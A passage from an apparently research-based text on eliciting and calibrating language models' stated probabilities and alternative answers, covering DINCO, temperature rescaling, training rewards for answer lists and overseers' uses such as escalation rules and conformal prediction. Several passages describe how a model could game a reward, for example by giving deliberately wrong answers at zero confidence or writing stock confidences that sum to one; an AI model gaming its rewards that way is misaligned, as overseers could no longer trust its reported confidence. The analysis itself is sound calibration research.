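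Models tend to state similar confidences for different answers. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that most stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100% (cited in Jhang, 2026, *Hearsay or Fact?*). If a model gives 95% to most of its answers, a reader can't use its confidence to decide which of them to check.

Rounding can also erase the order of the alternatives. One model classified the emotion in a sentence by someone who felt sad but expected to snap out of it. It gave 0.8 to sadness, 0.05 each to joy, love, anger and fear, and 0 to surprise. This answer is close to that of Reporter B in the earlier example, who knew the leading option but could not rank the rest.

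Small gaps between the probabilities a model states may not be reliable. Jhang asked models twice, in separate conversations, how likely a statement was to be true. The two answers differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 2.3 points for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. If a small model gives one alternative 15% and another 10%, asking again could easily reverse their order.

When a model rates each rival answer in a separate conversation, its confidences often add up to far more than one, as in the experiment by Matta and colleagues. When all the rivals appear in one prompt, the model can use simple arithmetic to make the figures sum to one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) point out in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that this hides the incoherence without removing the overconfidence that caused it. They therefore keep the questions separate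 and use the excess over one to correct the confidence.

### DINCO: dividing by the total

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), like iterative prompting, relies on the tendency of models to accept a claim in the prompt when they have little information about its subject. A model might assign a 60% probability to the claim that a person was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that the same person was born in 1990.

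The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It generates rival answers. Beam search is the preferred way to get them, but the analyst can also ask for a list.
3. In separate prompts, the model rates its confidence in its own answer and in each rival. The confidence can be a written number or the token probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct.
4. A small second model compares the answers. It reduces the weight of rivals that repeat one another and of rivals that don't contradict the original answer.
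5. The analyst divides the confidence in the original answer by the weighted total, then averages the result with the share of sampled replies that agree with that answer.

If f(a) is the confidence in the original answer and f(r) the confidence in a rival r with weight w(r), the division is

adjusted confidence = f(a) ÷ max(1, f(a) + Σ w(r) × f(r))

The maximum prevents the division from raising the confidence when the total is below one. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to 1980, 0.6 to 1990, 0.5 to 1985 and 0.8 to "around 1980". The last claim doesn't contradict the first, so its weight is close to zero and the total is about 1.7. The confidence in 1980 falls to 0.6 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.35. If two of five sampled replies say 1980, a share of 0.40, the final figure is the average of 0.35 and 0.40, or about 0.38.

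The division recovers the right confidence only if the prompt inflates confidence in all the rival claims by the same factor. That is plausible for neighbouring birth years, but less so when one rival is a famous name and another is obscure. Also, whenever the total exceeds one, the adjusted confidences of the listed answers sum to exactly one, which leaves no probability for unlisted answers, even if one of them is correct.

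Wang and Stengel-Eskin first checked whether the total is informative. Qwen3-8B rated ten claims for each of 1,000 trivia questions, and the totals were higher on average for the questions it had answered wrongly. People's separate probabilities also add up to more than one, as support theory predicts, but in the model the excess suggests that the answer may be wrong.

The table compares the methods' calibration errors. Each method that needs repeated calls or guesses gets ten. The first row uses the token probability of "yes". DINCO combines five rivals with five samples.

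| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer alone | 0.240 | 0.547 | 0.409 |
| Ten guesses in one reply | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.535 |
| Share of sampled answers | 0.236 | 0.220 | 0.170 |
| Confidence divided by the total | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.105 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.089 | 0.088 |

On the trivia questions, an answer's share of 100 samples was still worse calibrated than DINCO's confidence with ten calls. Without the comparison of meanings, the error of the simple division more than doubled, from 0.171 to 0.358.

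DINCO depends partly on token probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only GPT-4.1's written text, the calibration error rose to 0.161, which was still lower than for sampling. But the adjusted confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 61% of the time, compared with 75% for the share of sampled answers. The results also cover only the original answer. Dividing each rival's confidence by the same total would give a full distribution, but Wang and Stengel-Eskin didn't test whether its second answer would be any good.

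### Rescaling stated probabilities

Temperature scaling can also flatten overconfident stated distributions, but its usual formula takes logits. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows what goes wrong when the analyst treats stated probabilities as logits in this formula.

At a temperature of 1, the formula should leave a distribution unchanged. Instead, stated probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.35, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.21. Even a model that states complete certainty can't get more than

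e ÷ (K − 1 + e)

for its top answer among K options, which is 0.475 for four options and 0.044 for sixty. The fitted temperature then has to undo this flattening. On film reviews, where the stated probabilities were overconfident and needed a temperature above 1, the fit gave 0.31.

A low temperature can't fully repair the damage, because the formula exponentiates its inputs, which turns differences between probabilities into ratios. This distorts the unlikely alternatives most. The formula treats 0.10 against 0.05 the same as 0.55 against 0.50, although the first pair differs by a factor of two. At a temperature of 0.31, the first pair's odds shrink from 2 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1.

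The remedy is to take the logarithm of each stated probability before scaling. This is equivalent to the power formula given earlier for temperature scaling, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The researchers tried it with Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral on film reviews, six emotions and sixty kinds of spoken command. With greedy decoding, it lowered the calibration error in all nine combinations of model and task, for example from 0.169 to 0.049 for Mixtral on emotions.

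The log loss results are less encouraging. An even spread over six emotions has a log loss of ln 6, or 1.79. Before scaling, Claude 3's stated distributions scored 2.11 and Mixtral's 2.64, both worse than an even spread. After scaling, Mixtral improved to 1.98, but Claude 3 worsened to 2.30. The likely cause is that the models gave some options a probability of zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the analyst has to replace it with a small number, and the penalty is very large whenever that option is right. Temperature scaling can't fix this, which is a reason to tell the model not to give any option exactly zero.

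### Evidence on whole distributions

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues scored the full stated distributions of one model, Qwen3-4B. Its Brier scores over all options were 0.387 on MedQA, 0.452 on a general academic test and 1.190 on MedXpertQA, a very hard medical test. Giving all K options the same probability scores 1 − 1/K, which is always below 1, so the model's distributions did worse than that on MedXpertQA, where it was right 17% of the time. The better scores on the other two tests show that the distributions there contained information, but nearly all of it could be in the top answer, as the example of Reporters A and B showed.

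A medical study gives a better view of newer models' alternatives. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 the clinical details and a photograph for each of 200 patients. Each patient had one of four blistering diseases of the mouth, with 50 patients per disease, and the models had to give the four diseases probabilities that summed to 100%.

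Claude was right in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%, but Claude had a higher calibration error for the top diagnosis (0.251, compared with 0.083 for Gemini). Claude's error seems to come from too little confidence, since Claude was right in 97.9% of the 94 cases where it labelled its confidence as moderate (50% to 79%). Gemini was right in 72.2% of the 72 cases it labelled moderate. The two models' Brier scores were too close to tell apart, so a clinician who chose Gemini for its lower calibration error would get less accurate diagnoses without getting better probabilities overall.

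The study's results suggest that Claude's alternatives were informative, although it didn't measure calibration below the top diagnosis. Twelve of Claude's 16 errors were patients with linear IgA disease whom it diagnosed with mucous membrane pemphigoid. The study had 50 patients with linear IgA disease and 150 without it, which makes 7,500 pairs of one patient from each group. Claude gave the patient with the disease a higher probability of it in 99.3% of these pairs, so only about 53 were in the wrong order. Even if all 53 were among the 1,800 pairs that include a misdiagnosed patient, Claude still ordered at least 97% of those 1,800 correctly. The correct disease was therefore probably its second choice for most of the 12 patients. With only four options and 16 errors, though, this is an easy and very small test.

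Jhang studied a different kind of distribution, over the probability that a single statement is true. Jhang gave models a short description of a scene and prompted them to estimate how likely a statement about it was, before and after adding a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. One version of the prompt asked for a single probability, and the other asked for five estimates with weights, from which Jhang took the weighted average.

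The five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or lower, or 95% or higher) in all 15 model configurations. The share fell from 29.6% to 4.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 24.0% to 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Qwen3-8B also became less sensitive to evidence. The new sentence moved its single probability an average of 18.6 points in the right direction, but moved its weighted average only 10.7 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost no sensitivity. The scenes have no known true probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the more moderate figures were better calibrated.

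The weights carried information. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight responded to the evidence more than the weighted average did, and the weighted average responded more than a plain average. The exception was OLMo-2, whose weights summed to nearly one in fewer than a third of its replies. Jhang devised this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

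### Stated against sampled distributions

Asking a model to list answers with probabilities can also restore variety that post-training has removed. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes several replies to one request and gives each a probability. The researchers mainly measured the variety of the replies. According to Jhang, they also compared the stated probabilities of items such as states, countries and programming languages with how often those items occur in a body of text. A good match shows that the model can report how common an answer is, but not that it can report how likely the answer is to be right.

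Opinion surveys provide a clearer test because the target is a frequency. Meister and colleagues found in 2025 that the distributions models wrote out were closer to a population's opinions than the models' token probabilities were. This agrees with the survey results of Jang and colleagues, and both suggest that a model can retain information about a distribution that its choices no longer reflect.

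On factual questions, neither stated probabilities nor sampling is consistently better. Tian and colleagues found GPT-4's stated confidence better calibrated than the share of ten samples that gave the same answer. On the harder SimpleQA questions, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found the reverse for GPT-4.1, with errors of 0.338 for ten stated guesses and 0.220 for sampling. The two approaches can also disagree about the top answer. When Qwen3-8B rated ten beam-search answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, the answer it was most likely to generate was also its highest-rated on only 592. An answer that leads by both measures is a safer choice than one that leads by only one.

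### Stated intervals

When the answer is a quantity, the model can state an interval, and its errors are much like people's. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested models on estimation problems from school science competitions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, where each answer is a power of ten. For a group of small commercial models, 99% confidence intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time on average.

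Asking for higher confidence made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the truth 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. O'Hagan's course participants were similarly insensitive to the confidence level he asked for when they estimated the drive to Heathrow.

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model uses only a random slice of its own distribution each time it answers, and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% interval covers 0.90 × 0.65, or 59%, and a 99% interval covers 64%, which is close to the coverage they observed. But a model that writes nearly the same range whatever percentage is requested would produce the same figures. Repeating the question could help distinguish the two explanations. If the slices are random, the ends of the interval should vary widely between draws,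 and an analyst could recover the full range from the outermost ends. If the model has a habitual range, repeating the question would help much less.

Intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's output layer were wider than the ones it stated. The researchers took the model's token probabilities for each power of ten and kept the most probable values until they reached the required total. At the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, these intervals contained the truth 85%, 89% and 90% of the time. Because of their extra width, they scored worse than the stated intervals at the 90% level on a measure that penalises both misses and width, but they scored better at 95% and 99%.

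Seed questions can also correct the width of the intervals. For each seed question, the analyst measures how far the true value lies outside the stated interval. The analyst then finds the distance that would bring 99% of the true values inside and extends both ends of every new interval by that amount. This guarantees the right coverage on average if the new questions resemble the seed questions. However, easy questions get the same extension as hard ones, even when their intervals didn't need widening.

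### Anchoring and the missing answers

The closest evidence of anchoring on a first guess comes from Tian and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 either give an answer and a confidence in one reply, or give the answer first and its confidence in a second message. Giving the answer first made calibration worse on all three question sets, with calibration error rising from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA and from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ. Anchoring would produce this result, but the prompts also differed in other ways, and GPT-3.5 is now old. When the model gave two or four guesses, the effect was smaller, and on TriviaQA it disappeared.

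A direct test would give the model a randomly chosen first guess and measure how far its whole stated distribution moves towards that guess. The birth-year example and the experiments with suggested answers described earlier make this shift likely, but they measure confidence in only one answer at a time. An equally simple test would ask a model for probabilities over fixed bins that cover every possible value, then compare the resulting interval with one the model states directly. This would show whether using bins helps models as it helps people. The token-probability intervals are only a rough parallel, because the model never stated those probabilities.

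Models also seem to neglect the residual, the probability that the answer is not listed, though the evidence is indirect. When Wang and colleagues removed "None of the above" from the distribution prompt for open questions, the calibration error rose from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1. Without that option, the models assigned its probability to the listed answers.

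Even with that entry, a model can give its top answer too much probability. On HotpotQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-4.1 was right 68% of the time with a calibration error of 0.170. If all of that error was overconfidence, its top answers had an average probability of about 0.85. That left 0.15 for everything else, although the top answer was wrong 32% of the time. By the same calculation, Qwen3-4B left 0.34 when it should have left 0.66. Both models gave the other possibilities about half the probability they should have, which is close to the 41% of the missing probability that mechanics moved to "all other problems". But GPT-4.1's error was only 0.030 on a set of medical cases, so models don't always neglect the other possibilities this much.

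These figures combine the listed alternatives with the residual, so they can't show which of the two was too low. Researchers could separate them by repeating the fault-tree experiment on models and checking whether "none of the above" gains the probability of the removed causes. They could also test whether splitting one cause into its parts raises its total probability, as it usually does for people. None of the experiments described here includes either test with stated distributions.

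## Training models to report several answers

Users can prompt a model for alternatives, but they have to work with the tendencies it learned in training, and post-training usually teaches it to commit to one answer. Developers can change this by changing what they reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the program gives high scores to good lists of answers, the model should learn to write them.

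### What a reward for correctness teaches

Tests usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this scoring "I don't know" is never the best reply, whatever the model believes. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined are graded this way. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

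Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). This discourages guessing but doesn't bring out alternatives. A model that is 60% sure of its answer would simply say that it doesn't know.

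Rewarding correctness also removes answers that the model had good reason to consider, because always giving the likeliest answer earns more points than sometimes giving another. Right answers can even crowd out one another, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show with a simplified model of training. For two answers i and j,

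rate of change of ln(pᵢ ÷ pⱼ) = pᵢ × aᵢ − pⱼ × aⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the other 0.5 goes to wrong ones. The average reward is 0.5, so both right answers have a = 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10, and the more common answer pulls further ahead although the two are equally good.

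The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because when every answer the model gives earns the same reward, each a is zero and the ratio stops changing. Sinha and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they call this collapse unavoidable. They propose dividing each reward by the answer's share of the sampled batch, which gives rare right answers a larger reward. In theory, the probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards. If two answers had chances of 60% and 40% of being right, the model would give them in those proportions, though Sinha and colleagues didn't test that case. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good targets, their correction reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003, but the improvement was much smaller on a four-dimensional grid.

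### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write an answer and a confidence q, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a model gets an average reward of 0.36 by stating 0.6, but only 0.20 by stating certainty. For an answer with a 20% chance, it gets 0.04 by stating 0.2. The best policy is therefore to give the most likely answer with its true probability.

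Both terms are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could give an absurd answer with zero confidence and lose nothing, while an answer with an honest 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average. If the penalty is the log score, the model still does better by being deliberately wrong, even when it gets a point for being right. An honest 60% then earns an average of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero.

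Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them. Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, the same error a model would get by reporting full confidence every time. Adding the Brier penalty gave an accuracy of 62.1% and an error of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 with the penalty and 0.46 without it. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

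The choice of scoring rule matters in practice, even though all strictly proper rules reward honesty equally in theory. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of one model on yes-or-no questions about news events, using five of these rules as rewards. The copy trained with the Brier score was best at separating events that happened from those that didn't, and the copy trained with the log score had the lowest calibration error. The log score is safe here because the model only states a probability and can't choose an easier answer to be scored on.

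None of these rewards depends on the alternative answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) shows that Damani and colleagues' reward is equivalent to a full Brier score for a report that gives one answer a probability of q and every other answer zero. The paper recommends scoring all of a model's guesses this way but leaves that to future work.

### A reward for a list

Puri and colleagues extended the reward to a list. The model reasons once and then writes K different answers, each with its own confidence. If cᵢ is 1 when answer i is correct and 0 otherwise,

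reward = Σ cᵢ − (1 ÷ K) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

The first term gives one point for every correct answer, wherever it appears in the list. The second subtracts the average squared error of the confidences. Suppose a model lists three diagnoses with confidences of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and only one diagnosis can be correct. It earns 0.93 if the first is correct, 0.66 if the second is, and −0.14 if none is. The whole reward drops to zero if two answers are the same. On questions with one right answer, the model loses a separate format reward if its confidences add up to more than one. They may add up to less, which leaves some probability for answers not on the list.

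The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on medical cases, HotpotQA questions with evidence removed, and short programming problems. They compared it with a copy that they trained to give a single answer and sampled three times. They also trained the list-writing model with and without the Brier term. In the table, the first two columns of results compare single-answer training with list training, both without the Brier term. The last column shows how adding the term to list training affected Set ECE, the calibration error for the set as a whole.

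| Task | Average number correct, single → list | Top-answer accuracy, single → list | Set ECE, without → with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cases | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.13 → 0.02 |
| Questions with evidence removed | 0.17 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| Programming | 0.98 → 1.35 | 0.29 → 0.49 | 0.44 → 0.26 |

On the medical cases, the list contained 27% more correct diagnoses than three separate samples and used 57% as many tokens. The relative gain is safer to quote than the absolute numbers, because the paper calls the measure a count but gives a formula that divides by K. When the researchers drew 30 answers from each model, the model trained to give lists produced about eight different diagnoses per patient, compared with about four for the model trained to give a single answer.

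The accuracy of the first answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42. Training on lists may not be the cause, because the single-answer model's accuracy also fell to 0.42 on its first answer when the researchers simply asked it for three diagnoses. The reward also gives the model no reason to put its best answer first, since a correct diagnosis earns the same point in any position. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) instead bases its rewards on the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank, with a full point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. This improved its models' ranked lists. But a ranking doesn't show whether the first answer has a probability of 50% and the others almost none, or whether all the answers have similar probabilities.

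The questions with evidence removed have one right answer each, so they allow a rough check on the alternatives. The list-trained model's first answer was right on 19% of them, and its full list of three contained the right answer on 27%. So when its first answer was wrong, one of the other two was right about 10% of the time (8 of every 81 questions). By the same calculation, the rate was about 7% for the single-answer model when asked for a list and 4% for the untrained model. These rates are approximate because the published figures aren't fully consistent. Three samples from the single-answer model reportedly contained a right answer on 17% of questions, although one of those samples, picked at random, was right on 19%.

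A rule against duplicates forces the answers to differ in wording but not necessarily in substance. In one of Puri and colleagues' programming examples, the first and third programs both turn two numbers into text and compare the lengths. They count as different only because one stores the text first. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on this work, found that the variety within a model's lists stopped growing early in training when the reward was a single fixed score. The paper's own reward favours lists whose answers are good in different ways.

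### Confidences that add up to one

The Brier term barely helped on the questions with evidence removed, lowering set ECE only from 0.47 to 0.44. The model's confidence in its top answer was also much worse calibrated than that of a single-answer model trained with the same penalty (an error of 0.31 compared with 0.13). Puri and colleagues trace this to a strong tendency to make the three confidences add up to one. The right answer was in the list less than 30% of the time, so a calibrated model would usually have left more than 0.7 for answers it hadn't listed. Like the mechanics with the shortened fault tree, the model left too little probability for unlisted possibilities, even though its instructions, unlike theirs, didn't require it to account for the whole probability.

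The totals can't all have been one. If they had been, and the lists were right 27% of the time, Set ECE would have been 0.73. An error of 0.44 suggests an average total of about 0.71, if both figures come from the same questions.

Training did not correct the totals, even though lower ones would have earned more reward. The incentive was weak. Suppose the three answers had true probabilities of 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03, and the model stated 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Stating the true probabilities would have raised its expected reward by only about 0.06, while each right answer was worth a full point. The calibration penalty is averaged over the K answers, while the points for correctness are summed, so calibration counts for relatively less as the list grows. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen only behavior that a model already tries occasionally, and Puri and colleagues found that exploration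 during training did not overcome the habit.

The same habit may make the results on the medical cases look better than they are. In the two examples that Puri and colleagues print, the confidences add up to one: 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for one patient, and 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 for the other. Several diagnoses can be correct here, so the product rule described earlier gives the confidence in the set. That confidence is at least 0.70 for any three confidences that add up to one, and about 0.71 for both of these sets. If roughly that share of lists contained a correct diagnosis, a model could get a Set ECE near zero by always writing three similar numbers that add up to one, without judging the individual patient. A Set ECE of 0.02 therefore doesn't by itself show that the model judged each patient individually.

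### Training on a full distribution

A more direct way to get a residual is to have the model list it as a separate entry. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on the prompt that asks for several answers, a "None of the above" entry and confidences that sum to one. Replies whose confidences didn't sum to one got a reward of −1. For all other replies, they computed the reward by applying Damani and colleagues' formula to only the answer with the highest confidence.

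On open questions, training reduced Qwen3-4B's calibration error from 0.331 to 0.093. A version trained to give one confidence reached 0.254, and another trained to give two guesses reached 0.153. Training also reversed most of the harm this format had done to results on olympiad mathematics, raising accuracy from 67% to 74% and lowering calibration error from 0.305 to 0.205. The explicit entry may explain why this model handled hard open questions better than Puri and colleagues' model did, but the two teams used different models, questions and rewards, so the comparison is only suggestive.

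Wang and colleagues also compared the model's full Brier scores on three multiple-choice tests before and after training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.387 | 0.347 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.452 | 0.435 |
| MedXpertQA | 1.190 | 1.124 |

All three scores improved, though the last is still worse than the score from giving every option the same probability. More accurate confidence in the top answer could account for all of the improvement, because the reward doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability, and the full Brier score is insensitive to the order of the alternatives, as Reporters A and B showed. There is some evidence both for and against an improvement in the alternatives. After training, Qwen3-4B's lists contained the right answer more often at most levels of confidence, although the training didn't reward this. But another model,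 trained directly from its base version, often gave several candidates the same confidence.

The obvious next step is to reward the full Brier score, including the residual. This would need a safeguard, because a model could get a perfect score by listing absurd answers and giving "None of the above" a probability of one. Points for correct answers would have to outweigh the gain from doing this.

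### Training on known distributions

For real questions, we usually learn only which answer was right, not what probability each answer deserved. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* by using tasks with a known distribution. They told models to generate one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread. They trained 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 kinds of distribution and tested them on 12 other kinds.

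One version of the training sets a target probability for every token. Suppose the valid outputs are 1, 12 and 2, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each digit is a token. The targets for the first token are 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "2". After a "1", the targets are 0.625 for stopping and 0.375 for "2". The other version trains the model on random draws from the distribution, which takes about ten times as many updates.

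Both versions reduced the error on unfamiliar distributions by a median factor of two to four. This narrows the gap between the distributions models can describe and the ones they can sample from. Answers to requests such as naming a random city or animal also became more varied. In Qwen3-14B, the number of first tokens that together held 90% of the probability rose from 3.5 to 536 with token targets, and the share of distinct answers in 100 draws rose from 11% to 49%.

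The training generally made arithmetic reasoning worse. It also made GPT-OSS-20B's open-ended replies more varied but less useful, with a utility score that fell from 3.79 to 2.18. Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" to mean matching a requested distribution, not accurately estimating how likely an answer is to be right. Spreading probability over hundreds of cities is correct when a user asks for a random city, but it is a serious fault when the user asks for the capital of France. Their results show that training can shape a model's probabilities, but answering a factual question still requires working out which distribution is appropriate.

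A model's own samples can serve as a training target for any question. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) adds expressions of doubt to a model's sampled answers and trains the model on the result, so that its wording reflects how often it gives each answer. The stated distribution then matches the one the model samples from, but that distribution may be wrong. For example, a model that makes the same mistake in every sample would learn to state it confidently.

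### Revealing alternatives or inventing them

Training may improve a model's list of answers by bringing out alternatives that the model already held but had stopped giving, or by teaching it to write lists that look like a specialist's. Both kinds of list could be equally accurate on average, but only the first would show which other answers the model already held.

Several results suggest that correctness training hides alternatives without erasing them. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examined solution methods that a base model had found for mathematics problems but its trained version no longer used. Given the first calculation of such a solution, the trained model completed it correctly 85% of the time on one set of problems and 71% on another. However, these were different routes to the same right answer, not rival answers, and a capable model might also be able to continue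 a good opening that was new to it. On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that simple probes of a model's internal numbers recovered a well-calibrated confidence that its stated probability distorted. So, at least for a single forecast, the model contains information that training could teach it to report.

Puri and colleagues' medical results suggest a mixture. Asking the single-answer model for a list raised its score from 0.62 to 0.67 with no further training, so the prompt alone could achieve about 30% of the improvement to 0.79. The untrained model scored only 0.31 with a similar prompt, so training on single answers had already more than doubled the lists' score. Some of that gain must be new learning, but part of what the model learned may have been vocabulary rather than medicine, because the scoring required an exact match with the dataset's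 names for diseases, such as "Possible NSTEMI / STEMI".

One way to check whether training reveals alternatives or leads the model to invent them is to compare the trained model's lists with samples from the same model before training. *SelfReflect* (2025) provides a measure for this, which scores how well a written summary matches the distribution of a model's sampled answers. If training reveals alternatives, the second answer on the list should usually be one that the earlier model gave fairly often. But a mismatch wouldn't prove that the model invented the answer, because a model can recognise right answers that it never produces, as the thousand-sample experiment showed.

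A second check would test whether the alternatives depend on the case. Researchers could show another model only the first diagnosis, not the patient's symptoms, and ask it for two diagnoses that doctors often confuse with that one. If these were right as often as the trained model's second and third choices, those choices would add general knowledge about diseases but nothing about this patient.

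The clearest test would be to put competing answers into a model's training data in known proportions. Researchers could train the model on documents about invented people in which, say, 60% of the sources give one birthplace, 30% a second and 10% a third. They would then reward correct answers until the model gave only the first birthplace, and finally train it on unrelated questions to list several answers with probabilities. If it then listed the second and third birthplaces at about 0.3 and 0.1, the list training would have revealed a distribution that the model still held. If it listed other plausible towns instead, the training would have taught it only the list format. Testing a copy that had never read the documents would measure how often plausible guesses match the towns in the documents by chance. None of the studies described here includes this test, which needs only small models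 and synthetic text.

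## What an overseer can do with a model's alternatives

An overseer is whoever is responsible for a model's work, such as a hospital that uses one to sort incoming cases. Overseers can't check every answer, so they need to know which ones to check and what else to consider when they do. A model's alternatives can help with both. Overseers can also use the model's probabilities to improve automatic grading and to estimate how often it will do something harmful. Some of these uses depend on good calibration much more than others.

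### Sending a case to a human

The simplest escalation rule sends a case to a human when the probability of the top answer, p, falls below a threshold. If a wrong answer costs L, a review costs C and the reviewer is always right, a review is worth its cost when

(1 − p) × L > C

or when p is below 1 − C ÷ L. If an error costs twenty times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.95.

This threshold is correct only if the probabilities are calibrated. With the post-trained Qwen3-14B, nearly a quarter of the answers that skipped review would have been wrong. An overseer with a fixed number of reviewers can instead send them the tenth of cases with the lowest confidence. This requires only that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

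An overseer can also review the answers that a model changes. In the *Second Guess* experiment, which asked four small models each question twice, reviewing every changed answer would have meant checking 29% of the answers and would have caught half of the errors.

Another rule uses the gap between the top two probabilities, which people's confidence also seems to follow. A small gap suggests that rewording the question might change the answer, and it gives the reviewer a specific alternative answer to check. But if all errors are equally bad, the gap doesn't help estimate the expected harm, which depends only on the top probability.

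Neither rule is enough when some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose an overseer assigns a loss of 5 to a review and a loss of 100 to sending home a patient with appendicitis. A model gives one patient a 0.90 probability of a stomach bug and 0.08 of appendicitis. Sending her home has an expected loss of at least 8, so she needs a review. The model gives another patient 0.55 for a stomach bug and 0.45 for food poisoning. If confusing the two has a loss of only 1, the expected loss is 0.45, so a review isn't worthwhile even though the model is much less sure of the diagnosis.

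This version of the rule depends on the probabilities of unlikely alternatives. If the model had given appendicitis 0.04 instead of 0.08, the first patient would have gone home without a review. An overseer therefore has to test the accuracy of the lower probabilities before using it.

### Answer sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate

A reviewer who receives a case also needs to know which answers to consider. Conformal prediction is a method for building a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. It has four steps:

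1. The overseer collects n seed questions from the same source as the real ones.
2. For each seed question, the overseer computes a score for the right answer, which is one minus the probability the model gave it.
3. The overseer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the k-th as a threshold, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

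With 99 seed questions, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.93, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.07. If the model assigns a patient probabilities of 0.60 for appendicitis, 0.20 for a kidney stone, 0.10 for a bowel obstruction and 0.05 for each of two other diseases, the set contains the first three diagnoses.

The method works because the new question comes from the same source as the seed questions. The score of its right answer is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls in the first 90 places 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

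Poor probabilities make the sets larger. Reporter A, who ranks the alternatives correctly, can reach a rate of 80% by listing two options. Reporter B, who gives the last three options equal probability, must list all four, or an average of 2.5 if B breaks ties at random. Set size therefore shows how informative the alternatives are, which the top answer's calibration error can't show.

The guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose four fifths of a hospital's patients are routine, and their sets contain the right diagnosis 98% of the time. For the other fifth, the rate could be as low as 58% and the overall rate would still be 90%. The overseer can run the procedure separately for each known group of patients, but only if every group has enough seed questions.

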